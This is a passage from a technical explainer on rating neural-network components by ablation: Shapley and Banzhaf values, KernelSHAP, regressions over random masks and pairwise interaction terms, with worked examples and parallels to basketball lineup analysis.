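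Marichal and Mathonet (2010), in *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games*, treat all these ratings as one family. They also show that the Banzhaf value is an average over keep rates in which each component has its own independent keep rate. A large network then nearly always has about half of its components on, whereas a shared keep rate makes nearly full and nearly empty networks as common as half-full ones.

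Shapley and Banzhaf values differ only when components interact in groups of three or more. If an effect needs *t* components to be on together, a regression at keep rate *p* credits each with *p*ᵗ⁻¹ of it. The Shapley value is the average of this share over all keep rates from 0 to 1, which is 1/*t*, and the Banzhaf value is the share at a keep rate of 0.5. Both are one half for pairs, so if components interact only in pairs, a regression at a keep rate of 0.5 gives exactly the Shapley values. When an effect needs five components, each gets a fifth of it as a Shapley value but only a sixteenth as a Banzhaf value.

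In the two-head network from the first section, Shapley values divide the 2.5 from the shared path equally between the heads. This gives the early head 0.2 + 1.25 = 1.45 and the later head 0.5 + 1.25 = 1.75. The two values add up to 3.2, the effect of removing both heads.

When one component opposes another, Shapley values also split the resulting reduction between them. In the earlier example, where a component adds *x* and a neuron responds by subtracting 0.7*x*, the component gets 0.65*x* and the neuron gets −0.35*x*. These add up to the pair's joint contribution of 0.3*x*.

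### What the fixed total buys and costs

At any keep rate *p*, the coefficients add up to the derivative of the average output with respect to *p*. In the example this derivative is 4*p* − 3*p*², so the total credit depends on the keep rate the researcher chooses. Shapley values average the coefficients over all keep rates from 0 to 1, so they always add up to the full rise in output between keeping no components and keeping all of them.

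With a fixed total, a researcher can describe a rating as a share of the output, such as two thirds for A, and can compare a group's summed ratings with those of the rest of the network. A researcher could instead rescale the regression's ratings to the right sum, which at *p* = 0.5 would give A 0.6 and B and C 0.2 each. But the scaling factor would differ between inputs, so the ratings would no longer be additive.

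The total doesn't matter for a ranking, because multiplying every rating by the same positive number leaves the order unchanged. Wang and Jia (2022) make this argument in *Data Banzhaf* about rating training examples, which is usually done to find the best or worst ones. The total also depends on the ablation value, since it includes the output of a network with every component replaced.

Shapley values add up to the right total only if they include heavily damaged networks. Half of the weight falls on keep rates below 0.5, and a tenth on keep rates below 0.1. The ResNets that Shah and colleagues studied performed much worse with only 15% of filters off, so most keep rates produce models that barely work.

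How much this distorts the ratings depends on the output being measured. If a broken network always scores zero, restoring one component changes nothing, so all the credit comes from keep rates at which the network works at least partly, though these may still be far from the intact state. A logit can keep changing as more components are removed, long after the model has stopped giving sensible answers, and these changes count as much as any others.

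Redundancy is easier to handle with Shapley values. In a regression, each of *k* interchangeable components has a coefficient of (1 − *p*)ᵏ⁻¹, where *p* is the keep rate, so their combined credit depends on *p*. The Shapley value averages this coefficient over all keep rates from 0 to 1. The average is 1/*k*, so the copies together get exactly the credit that one would get alone.

However, *k* components that all need each other also get 1/*k* each, because *pᵏ*⁻¹ also averages 1/*k* over all keep rates *p*. A Shapley value of 0.5 could therefore belong to a component with a perfect substitute or to one that is useless without its partner. Regressions at two keep rates would distinguish these cases.

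### KernelSHAP is a lineup regression

KernelSHAP (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) calculates Shapley values with a weighted regression. It is mostly used to rate a model's inputs. For example, *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rates image patches and words by how far they push a vision–language model towards the answer it would give without the image.

The regression is the same as in COAR apart from two changes. Each mask with *s* of the *n* players on gets the weight

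(*n* − 1) / [(number of masks with *s* on) × *s* × (*n* − *s*)]

and the ratings have to add up to the total. With three components, all six masks between empty and full have the same weight. Let B and C each have the rating *b*, which leaves 1 − 2*b* for A. The squared errors then add up to (1 − 2*b*)² + 8*b*², which is smallest when *b* is 1/6.

With more components, the weights favour masks that are nearly empty or nearly full. If a researcher drew masks for the 1,024 heads of LLaVA-1.5-7B in proportion to these weights, about 39% of the masks would have at most ten heads on or at most ten off. COAR and head attribution never use such masks.

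The constraint on the sum could be useful even without the weights, because it would fix the zero point, which masks of a single size leave undetermined. In the earlier example with contributions of 3, 2 and 1, two more runs, one with everything on and one with everything off, would show that the contributions total 6, which is enough to fix the zero point. If the effects were not additive, the zero point would still be clearly defined.

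The regression that Lin and colleagues use for training data, which varies the keep rate, is another way to estimate Shapley values. The numbers they use to code the masks grow without limit as the keep rate approaches 0 or 1, so in practice the keep rates can't get too close to either. With keep rates between 0.1 and 0.9, A would get 0.70 and B and C would get 0.20 each, which is close to the Shapley values but adds up to 1.09.

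### Shapley values for parts of a network

The best-known early use on networks is from Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*. They rated the 17,216 filters of Inception-v3, an image classifier, by their contribution to its accuracy. To switch a filter off, they replaced its output with its average over a set of images. They estimated the values from random orders, and saved computation in two ways:

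- They removed filters one at a time from the intact network and stopped once its accuracy fell below a threshold, since later removals would change almost nothing.
- They stopped measuring a filter once it was clearly inside or outside the top 100.

In a smaller network, each of these cut the work by about a factor of ten.

Removing the 10 filters with the highest Shapley values lowered Inception-v3's accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing 20 lowered it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters had no effect. Ghorbani and Zou also looked for filters that matter for one class, such as zebras or dumbbells. In the four classes they show, removing the filters with the highest Shapley values lowered accuracy on that class more than removing the filters that single ablation ranked highest.

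That agrees with the results for head attribution. Both experiments start from the intact network, and in both, averaging over damaged networks finds sets of components that do more damage when ablated than the sets found by single ablation. Ghorbani and Zou did not test a regression.

Researchers also used Shapley values to repair a network that classified faces by gender. The network correctly classified only 54.7% of the Black women in a test set. Switching off the filters with the most negative values raised this to 81.9%, and accuracy on the network's original data fell only slightly.

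Dixit and colleagues applied the same idea, under the name multi-perturbation Shapley analysis, to Mixtral 8x7B. This language model has eight experts in each of 32 layers, and its router sends each token to two of the eight. They removed experts at random, which avoided the collinearity that the router's choices would create. They tested the model on arithmetic, identifying languages and naming capital cities.

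One expert in an early layer stood out on every task. Removing it alone reduced accuracy by 16%, while removing all the other experts in its layer made little difference. Dixit and colleagues then tested the arithmetic ratings on school mathematics problems, of which the intact model solved about 65%. Removing the 70 lowest-rated experts reduced accuracy by 14%, about as much as removing a single highly rated one. When the 40 highest-rated experts were removed, the model solved none of the problems. The ratings therefore carry over to a related task, but the researchers did not check whether removing experts one at a time would have identified the same ones.

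Shapley values can be calculated exactly when there are very few players. *Circuit Fingerprints* (Saurez, Sengar and Har, 2026) divides an attention head's importance between its queries, keys and values, the three inputs that determine where it attends and what it copies. With these three as the players, there are only eight combinations per head. In the indirect-object circuit, the name movers depend mainly on their queries, and the heads that steer them depend mainly on their keys.

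Not every method with "Shapley" in its description measures what a component does for the output. Bouchaffra (2026), in *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads*, prunes heads without ablating any to obtain the ratings. The worth of a set of heads is the joint entropy of the positions they attend to most, which measures how varied and unpredictable those positions are. The rating keeps only the terms for single heads and pairs:

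rating = the head's own entropy + ½ × sum over other heads of the information the two share

Pruning the lowest-rated 20% of heads in GPT-2 raised its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 28.4 to 33.4. Pruning the same number at random raised it to about 38.0. With fewer than about 12% of heads pruned, random pruning sometimes gave lower perplexity than pruning by rating.

The rating also seems to have a sign error. When two heads share information, their joint entropy is lower than the sum of their separate entropies, so the term for a pair should be negative under Bouchaffra's general formula. The rating makes it positive, so a head scores higher the more it duplicates others, which protects redundant heads from pruning. The result is therefore weak evidence about Shapley values and no evidence about ratings based on ablation.

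### Sampled orders or regression?

Dixit and colleagues sampled 1,000 orderings of Mixtral's 256 experts, which gave about 256,000 masks. The analysis took just under nine days on one graphics card. Twenty orderings would have taken about four hours, but the standard errors would have been seven times as large.

A regression is somewhat more efficient than estimating Shapley values from sampled orderings. Each run in an ordering measures the effect of one component, while each run in a regression helps to rate all of them. But the regression's outputs vary much more from run to run, because every component changes at once. If components interact only in pairs, with effects of similar size and random sign, a regression at a keep rate of 0.5 needs about half as many runs as sampled orderings for the same precision.

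Drawing masks in pairs can make both methods converge faster. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, reports that KernelSHAP converges about ten times as fast when each mask comes with its opposite, in which every component that was on is off and vice versa. At a keep rate of 0.5, for example, an interaction between two components affects both runs equally, so it cancels when the researcher subtracts one output from the other. Following each order with its reverse has the same benefit. COAR and head attribution cannot use opposite masks as they stand, because the opposite of a mask that ablates 5% of components ablates 95%.

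*Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (Witter, Liu and Musco, 2025) combines the two approaches. Its method fits a model to the outputs, calculates that model's Shapley values exactly, and corrects those values using the model's errors on other runs. The correction removes the bias of a purely regression-based estimate. The model can be a set of decision trees, which can represent interactions. On eight datasets with input features as players, the estimates' error was up to 11 times lower than with sampled orders and up to 6.5 times lower than with KernelSHAP.

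These gains require many runs, because with few the trees learn too little and KernelSHAP does better. The tests used between 10 and 640 runs per player, while most of the published regressions on networks used fewer than eight per component.

### Noise in the output

Wang and Jia compared how consistent different ratings are when the output varies randomly. They trained a network on subsets of an image dataset and rated each image by its effect on accuracy, then repeated this five times with different random seeds. The average rank correlation between repetitions was about 0.001 for single removals, 0.038 for Shapley values and 0.856 for Banzhaf values.

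Shapley values give 1/*n* of their weight to the single comparison with all other members present and another 1/*n* to the one with none present, so an error in either can shift a rating noticeably. Banzhaf values weight all 2ⁿ⁻¹ comparisons equally. Wang and Jia prove that equal weighting allows the largest worst-case error before two ratings change places.

Their estimate of the Banzhaf value is the same difference between two averages that gives a regression coefficient at a keep rate of 0.5. They prove that no choice of masks makes this simple difference equal to the Shapley value, so Shapley estimates need weights or orderings.

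The result matters less for ablation than for training, because ablation runs have little noise unless the researcher draws replacement values at random or measures accuracy on a new batch of inputs in each run. The steadier rating is also not always more useful. When Wang and Jia used the ratings to find mislabelled examples in 13 datasets, Banzhaf values did better than Shapley values in eight, worse in four and equally well in one.

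### Objections to Shapley values as explanations

One objection to Shapley values is that fairness is the wrong goal. The axioms define how to divide a total, but a researcher usually wants to know which components to study, remove or repair. Liu and colleagues compared methods for ranking input features by removing the features each method ranked highest and retraining the model. In the four cases where they could calculate exact Shapley values, removing the features with the highest values hurt the model most in only one. Estimates or regression coefficients can therefore be close to the true Shapley values without being the best guide to what matters.

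Another objection is that Shapley values can give credit to an input that the outcome does not depend on. *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects* (2026) discusses an unused input that is correlated with a used one. The unused input gets credit because it helps to predict the outcome when the used input is missing, and this credit grows with the square of the correlation. Some statisticians prefer a rule that gives such an input no credit.

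This problem resembles the one in basketball, where a player who contributes little gets some of the star's credit because the two usually play together. It does not arise when components are ablated, because ablating a component that the network does not use never changes the output, whatever else is masked. Such a component gets zero both as a Shapley value and in a regression with enough random masks.

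Symmetry is harder to defend, since it gives the idle backup C as much credit as B. A's Shapley value also rises as backups are added, from 1/2 with one writer and no backup to 2/3 with one backup and 3/4 with two, although the intact network produces the same answer in the same way each time. A regression has the same weakness. At a keep rate of 0.5, A's rating rises from 0.5 to 0.75 and then 0.875, but at a keep rate of 0.95 it starts at 0.95 and hardly changes.

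Dixit and colleagues acknowledge two limits that apply to both methods. Individual ratings cannot show which components overlap or depend on each other, and they show what a component contributes but not how.

The objection to damaged networks is weaker for a regression with a higher keep rate. A researcher can also average over part of the range, such as keep rates from 0.8 to 1, but the ratings are then not guaranteed to add up to a fixed total. In the example, this gives A 0.99 and B and C 0.09 each, much closer to single ablation than to the Shapley values. The researcher has to choose the range by judging which damaged networks are relevant, whereas for Shapley values the range follows from the requirement that the ratings add up.

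## Can combinations of components be credited?

Regressions at two keep rates can show whether a component has a substitute or needs a partner, but not which component is the substitute or partner. To find out, a researcher can give each pair its own coefficient by adding a column to the regression that equals 1 only in runs where both components are on.

For components X and Y, the new column is the product XY. If either component can produce the output alone, the output is X + Y − XY, so the pair's coefficient is −1. If the output requires both components, it is XY, so the coefficient is 1.

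### Adding pairs and triples

The same notation works for the network in which A enables B and C, and C is B's backup:

output = AB + AC − ABC

No component has a term of its own, because none produces anything alone. The positive terms, AB and AC, represent enabling, since A and B together produce an output that neither produces alone, and so do A and C. The negative term, −ABC, represents backup. When all three components are on, adding AB and AC would count the same answer twice, so this term subtracts the duplicate.

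If the regression includes pairs but no triples, it spreads the effect of the triple over the smaller terms. The table shows the results at a keep rate of 0.5.

| Terms included | A | B | C | AB | AC | BC | ABC | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single components | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | – | – | – | – | 73% |
| Singles and pairs | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | – | 93% |
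| Singles, pairs and the triple | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 100% |

The middle row shows the backup relationship as a negative coefficient for B and C. The coefficients for single components shrink as terms are added for larger groups, so the single-component coefficients no longer serve as overall ratings.

With independent masks and enough runs, a pair's coefficient in the middle row is the average of

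(output with both on) − (output with only the first on) − (output with only the second on) + (output with neither on)

over random states of the other components. At keep rate *p*, this average is 1 − *p* for A with B and for A with C, and −*p* for B with C. At a keep rate of 0.95, B and C each have a rating of only 0.05, but their pair has a coefficient of −0.95. Pair terms can therefore reveal a backup that light ablation would otherwise miss.

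This coefficient is imprecise because B and C are both off in only one run in 400. In general, a pair's standard error is 1/√(*p*(1 − *p*)) times that of a single rating. Estimating a pair as precisely as a single component therefore takes 4 times as many runs at a keep rate of 0.5 and 21 times as many at 0.95.

The number of terms is a bigger obstacle. The 1,024 heads of LLaVA-1.5-7B form 523,776 pairs and about 178 million triples, and least squares needs more runs than terms. At the speed Kim and colleagues reported, the pairs alone would take at least 42 hours per image instead of less than one hour.

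### Pairs of heads in known circuits

Researchers can avoid this computation by testing only the pairs in an already mapped circuit. In GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit, Vaidyanathan and colleagues paired each of the four heads that steer the name movers' attention with each of the nine earlier heads that feed into those four. In all 36 pairs, each head had less effect once the other was ablated, which is the pattern of enabling. Vaidyanathan and colleagues give these pairs negative scores because their sign convention is the reverse of the one used here.

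*The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) scores the 45 pairs among ten heads of the same circuit. Each pair gets separate scores for synergy (each head depends on the other) and redundancy, because the two can cancel in a single number. Induction heads and the steering heads had the strongest synergy, 0.383, and a redundancy of only 0.003. Induction heads and duplicate-token heads, which both detect the repeated name, had a redundancy of 0.226 and no synergy. Three heads, including name movers 9.9 and 10.0, had almost no effect when ablated alone but contributed substantially in pairs.

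The sign of an interaction is easy to misread. If two heads can replace each other, the damage from ablating both should exceed the sum of the damage from ablating each alone, as it did for GPT-2's name movers and their backups. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) makes this comparison for each pair of six heads in a transformer that classifies jets, the sprays of particles produced in high-energy collisions. It interprets one pair as redundant even though the joint damage (0.73) was less than the sum (2.24). Ablating at least one of these heads alone must have done more damage than ablating both, which suggests that one head's output is harmful without the other.

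### Lineups in basketball

Basketball analysts have the same problem of too many terms, but their data is much noisier and they can't choose the lineups. *Identifying group contributions in NBA lineups with spectral analysis* (Devlin and Uminsky, 2020) splits a team's results into separate parts for individuals, pairs, triples, groups of four and full lineups. It demonstrates the method on an invented two-a-side game with five players, in which the average lineup has a margin of 36.6.

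| Lineup | Margin | Average | First player | Second player | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Players 2 and 3 | 93 | 36.6 | 9.9 | 24.5 | 22.0 |
| Players 1 and 5 | 58 | 36.6 | −15.1 | −11.8 | 48.3 |

Players 2 and 3 have the best margin of any lineup, but much of it comes from their individual strengths. Players 1 and 5 do badly with other teammates but much better together, so they have the largest pair effect.

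For a real team, the method has four steps:

1. Take the 15 players with the most possessions, who can form 3,003 lineups of five.
2. Record each lineup's total margin over the season.
3. Split these totals into parts that do not overlap, so that a triple's score excludes what its members and pairs contribute.
4. Divide each group's score by the logarithm of the possessions it played.

On the 2015–16 Golden State Warriors, the triple of Draymond Green, Stephen Curry and Klay Thompson had a score of 12.6, more than twice that of any other triple. Shaun Livingston and Thompson together outscored opponents by 112 points, but their pair score was −3.6, so Devlin and Uminsky attribute that success to other combinations. When they instead fitted a ridge regression with a term for every group, the Green–Curry–Thompson triple ranked only third.

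The researchers did not test whether the scores predict later games. They resampled the Boston Celtics' season 500 times, and one pair with a positive total margin got a negative pair score in 91% of the resampled seasons, which shows some stability. Using total margins creates another problem, because a lineup's total is its margin per possession multiplied by its possessions, and a lineup that never plays gets zero. Two good players whom the coach often uses together can therefore get a positive pair score even if their effects per possession simply add. Pairs accounted for 4.8% of the variation in the Celtics' totals and 9.2% in the Warriors', compared with 3% when the researchers shuffled the totals among lineups at random. Coaches' choices about which players to use together could explain part of that excess.

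In *Hypergraph adjusted plus-minus*, Josephs and Upton try three ways to rate groups of any size. The most direct method adds a column for each pair and uses a ridge penalty. They consider this impractical for larger groups.

Their second method, which gives the paper its name, adds rows instead of columns. Each new row records the total margin while a particular pair or trio was on the court. The regression still has only one coefficient per player, and a pair's rating is the sum of its members' coefficients. For the 2021–22 Philadelphia 76ers, Joel Embiid gets 14.1, James Harden 8.9 and the two together 22.9, which differs from the sum only by rounding. The method can therefore rank pairs, but it cannot detect when two players contribute more together than the sum of their individual contributions.

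The third method gives every group its own value and penalises differences between groups that share members. Embiid and Harden again rank first among the pairs, while Embiid and Tyrese Maxey, who had the best raw margin, fall to tenth. These values can reflect chemistry between players, but they do not separate it from individual quality. Josephs and Upton evaluated the methods by comparing the resulting rankings of individual players with those of other published ratings, which does not test the ratings for pairs.

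Petridis and Pelechrinis did test predictions. Their method, L-RAPM, rates whole lineups. A team uses more than 600 lineups in a season, for about 25 to 30 possessions each, and over 30 possessions a single three-point shot changes a lineup's scoring rate by 10 points per 100 possessions. The method therefore starts from what is known about the players:

1. Fit RAPM to the previous season, with separate ratings for offence and defence.
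2. Add the five players' ratings to the league average to get a starting value for each lineup.
3. Fit a ridge regression with one variable per lineup, pulling each rating towards its starting value instead of towards zero.

L-RAPM generally predicted the points scored on each possession better than the lineups' raw scoring rates did. The predictions covered every week of the 2023–24 season from the fifth onwards, using the earlier weeks as data. The gains were largest for lineups that had played little, and the raw rates did almost as well for lineups with more than 500 possessions. For lineups that had never played, L-RAPM's error was about 5% lower than the error from predicting the league average.

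That last gain doesn't come from modeling interactions, since the prediction for a new lineup is just the sum of its players' ratings. The main comparison doesn't isolate the effect of interactions either, because it compares L-RAPM with raw rates, not with the starting values alone. The results show that player ratings help to predict how lineups perform, but not that a lineup's performance differs predictably from the sum of its players' ratings.

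### Searching for a few large interactions

Networks allow far more observations than a basketball season, but still too few to estimate every possible interaction. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) assumes that only a few interactions are large and searches for those. The paper applies this method to a model's inputs, such as the words of a film review, by masking random-looking sets of them.

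They write the output as a sum of terms, one for each set of words. Each term adds or subtracts a fixed amount, depending on whether an even or odd number of the set's words are present. The search works as follows:

1. Choose masks in structured batches, so that the outputs reveal the sums of 256 groups of terms.
2. Repeat each batch with selected words switched from present to absent or the reverse. A term changes sign if the switch affects an odd number of its words.
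3. If a group contains only one large term, use its pattern of sign changes to identify the words. The patterns come from an error-correcting code, so the method tolerates some noise.
4. Subtract the terms found so far and search the groups again.

The number of runs grows slowly, from 16,128 for about ten inputs to 43,008 for one or two thousand. The table shows how much variance each method explained on new random masks. The linear fit is a ridge regression with one coefficient per input, which is a lineup regression with words or sentences as the players.

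| Task | Inputs | Runs | Linear fit | All pairs | SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging film reviews | 32–63 words | 21,504–27,648 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Judging film reviews | 512–1,013 words | 39,168–43,008 | 0.61 | – | 0.73 |
| Questions about a paragraph | 32–63 words | 21,504–27,648 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Questions about several articles | 32–63 sentences | 21,504–27,648 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
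| Questions about several articles | 64–127 sentences | 27,648–31,488 | 0.53 | – | 0.63 |

On short inputs, a regression that included every pair achieved most of the improvement, and on one task it did slightly better than SPEX. Unlike this regression, SPEX still works when there are too many pairs to list. According to *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026), SPEX should transfer easily to other models because it uses only inputs and outputs, but researchers have tested it on only a few datasets.

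In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduced the number of runs about tenfold. They noticed that when a large set of words has a large term, the sets with one word fewer usually do too. Enabling and backup both produce this pattern. For example, in the A, B, C network, every component and every pair has a non-zero coefficient in the regression with pairs. Decision trees are good at learning such nested effects, so the method fits a series of small trees to the outputs under random masks. It then converts the trees exactly into interaction terms and keeps the largest. About 200 terms were enough on two of the tasks.

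They also applied ProxySPEX to attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B, using multiple-choice questions on US history. They studied three groups of three adjacent layers, with 96 heads in each group, and made 5,000 runs per group. In each run, they zeroed a random set of heads, rescaled the remaining heads' output to compensate, and recorded the model's accuracy on 120 questions. At 1.7 seconds per run, each group took about two and a half hours. They then used the fitted terms to choose which heads to keep.

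On the other 111 questions, the model was consistently more accurate with the heads that ProxySPEX selected than with those selected by a lasso on single heads. It was also more accurate than with the best of 5,000 random selections. Interactions, especially between heads in the same layer, explained a larger share of the fitted output in the deeper layers.

This is direct evidence that interactions matter for choosing sets of heads. However, with 111 questions, one answer changes the accuracy by almost a percentage point. Each experiment also ablated heads in only three neighbouring layers, so it could not detect an early head that enables another head 20 layers later. The individual interactions were not checked against a known circuit.

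### Shapley values for pairs

The Shapley interaction index extends Shapley values to pairs. *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) expresses it as an average over all keep rates from 0 to 1. The quantity averaged is the four-part difference that a pair's regression coefficient measures. In the example, the index is 0.5 for A with B and for A with C, and −0.5 for B with C. These values match the regression coefficients at a keep rate of 0.5, but the index and the coefficients would differ if four or more components interacted.

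*Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks* (2025) explains that other versions differ in how they treat larger groups. The Shapley–Taylor index, for example, assigns the effects of groups too large to get a score to the largest groups that do. If those are pairs, it divides the −1 for ABC equally among the three pairs, so their scores are 2/3, 2/3 and −1/3, which add up to the full output of 1.

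A researcher who has fitted interaction terms with SPEX or ProxySPEX can convert them into any of these indices without further runs. The number of runs needed therefore depends much less on the choice of index than on which interactions the researcher estimates.

### When are interaction terms worth the cost?

Estimating a term for every pair of components is feasible in a small network. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads, and 50,000 runs at a keep rate of 0.5 would give each pair's estimate a standard error of about σ/50, where σ is the typical size of the error left after fitting the pairs. In a larger network, a researcher could rate single components first and then add terms only for the 1,225 pairs among the top 50. The first stage should ablate many components per run, because otherwise backup components may not reach the top 50.

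A researcher who suspects that two particular components interact can test this in the otherwise intact network with four runs: one with everything on, one with only the first component off, one with only the second off, and one with both off. This test misses interactions that appear only when a third component is also off, as when one component is a backup for several name movers.

Interaction terms often add little to a ranking of components. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, the single-head ratings already explained most of the variance, which left little for interactions to explain. In ResNet-50, interactions seem to account for nearly half of the variance, but the filters form 258 million pairs. Only a sparse search could cover that many, and it would work only if a few interactions dominated. Interaction terms are most worth including when the aim is to prune many components at once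 or to learn which ones depend on each other.

### Which component enables which?

A positive term for A and B is the same whether A helps B or B helps A. Basketball lineup data can't distinguish the two cases. In a transformer, information flows only from earlier layers to later ones, so if one head enables the other, it must be the earlier one.

Two components can interact even if neither enables the other. Attention heads in the same layer cannot exchange information, so an interaction between them must arise later in the model, perhaps because a later component needs both, or it may come from how the researcher measures the output. Suppose two heads each add 1 to the right answer's margin, and the model answers correctly only when the margin exceeds 1.5. Their effects on the margin add up exactly, but the heads seem to depend on each other when the researcher measures accuracy.

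To establish direction, researchers have to trace the path between the components. Chen and colleagues' method does this from a single ordinary run and labels each link by which part of the later head it enters. A link through the queries affects where the head attends, and a link through the values affects what it copies.

Some components get credit on every prompt, so Chen and colleagues repeated their traces on prompts with three different names, which have no repeated name to detect. The documented heads in layers 2 to 6 appeared in the traces 30 to 70 percentage points less often, and the strongest undocumented components appeared at most 19 points less often. Path patching can then test whether a link affects the answer.
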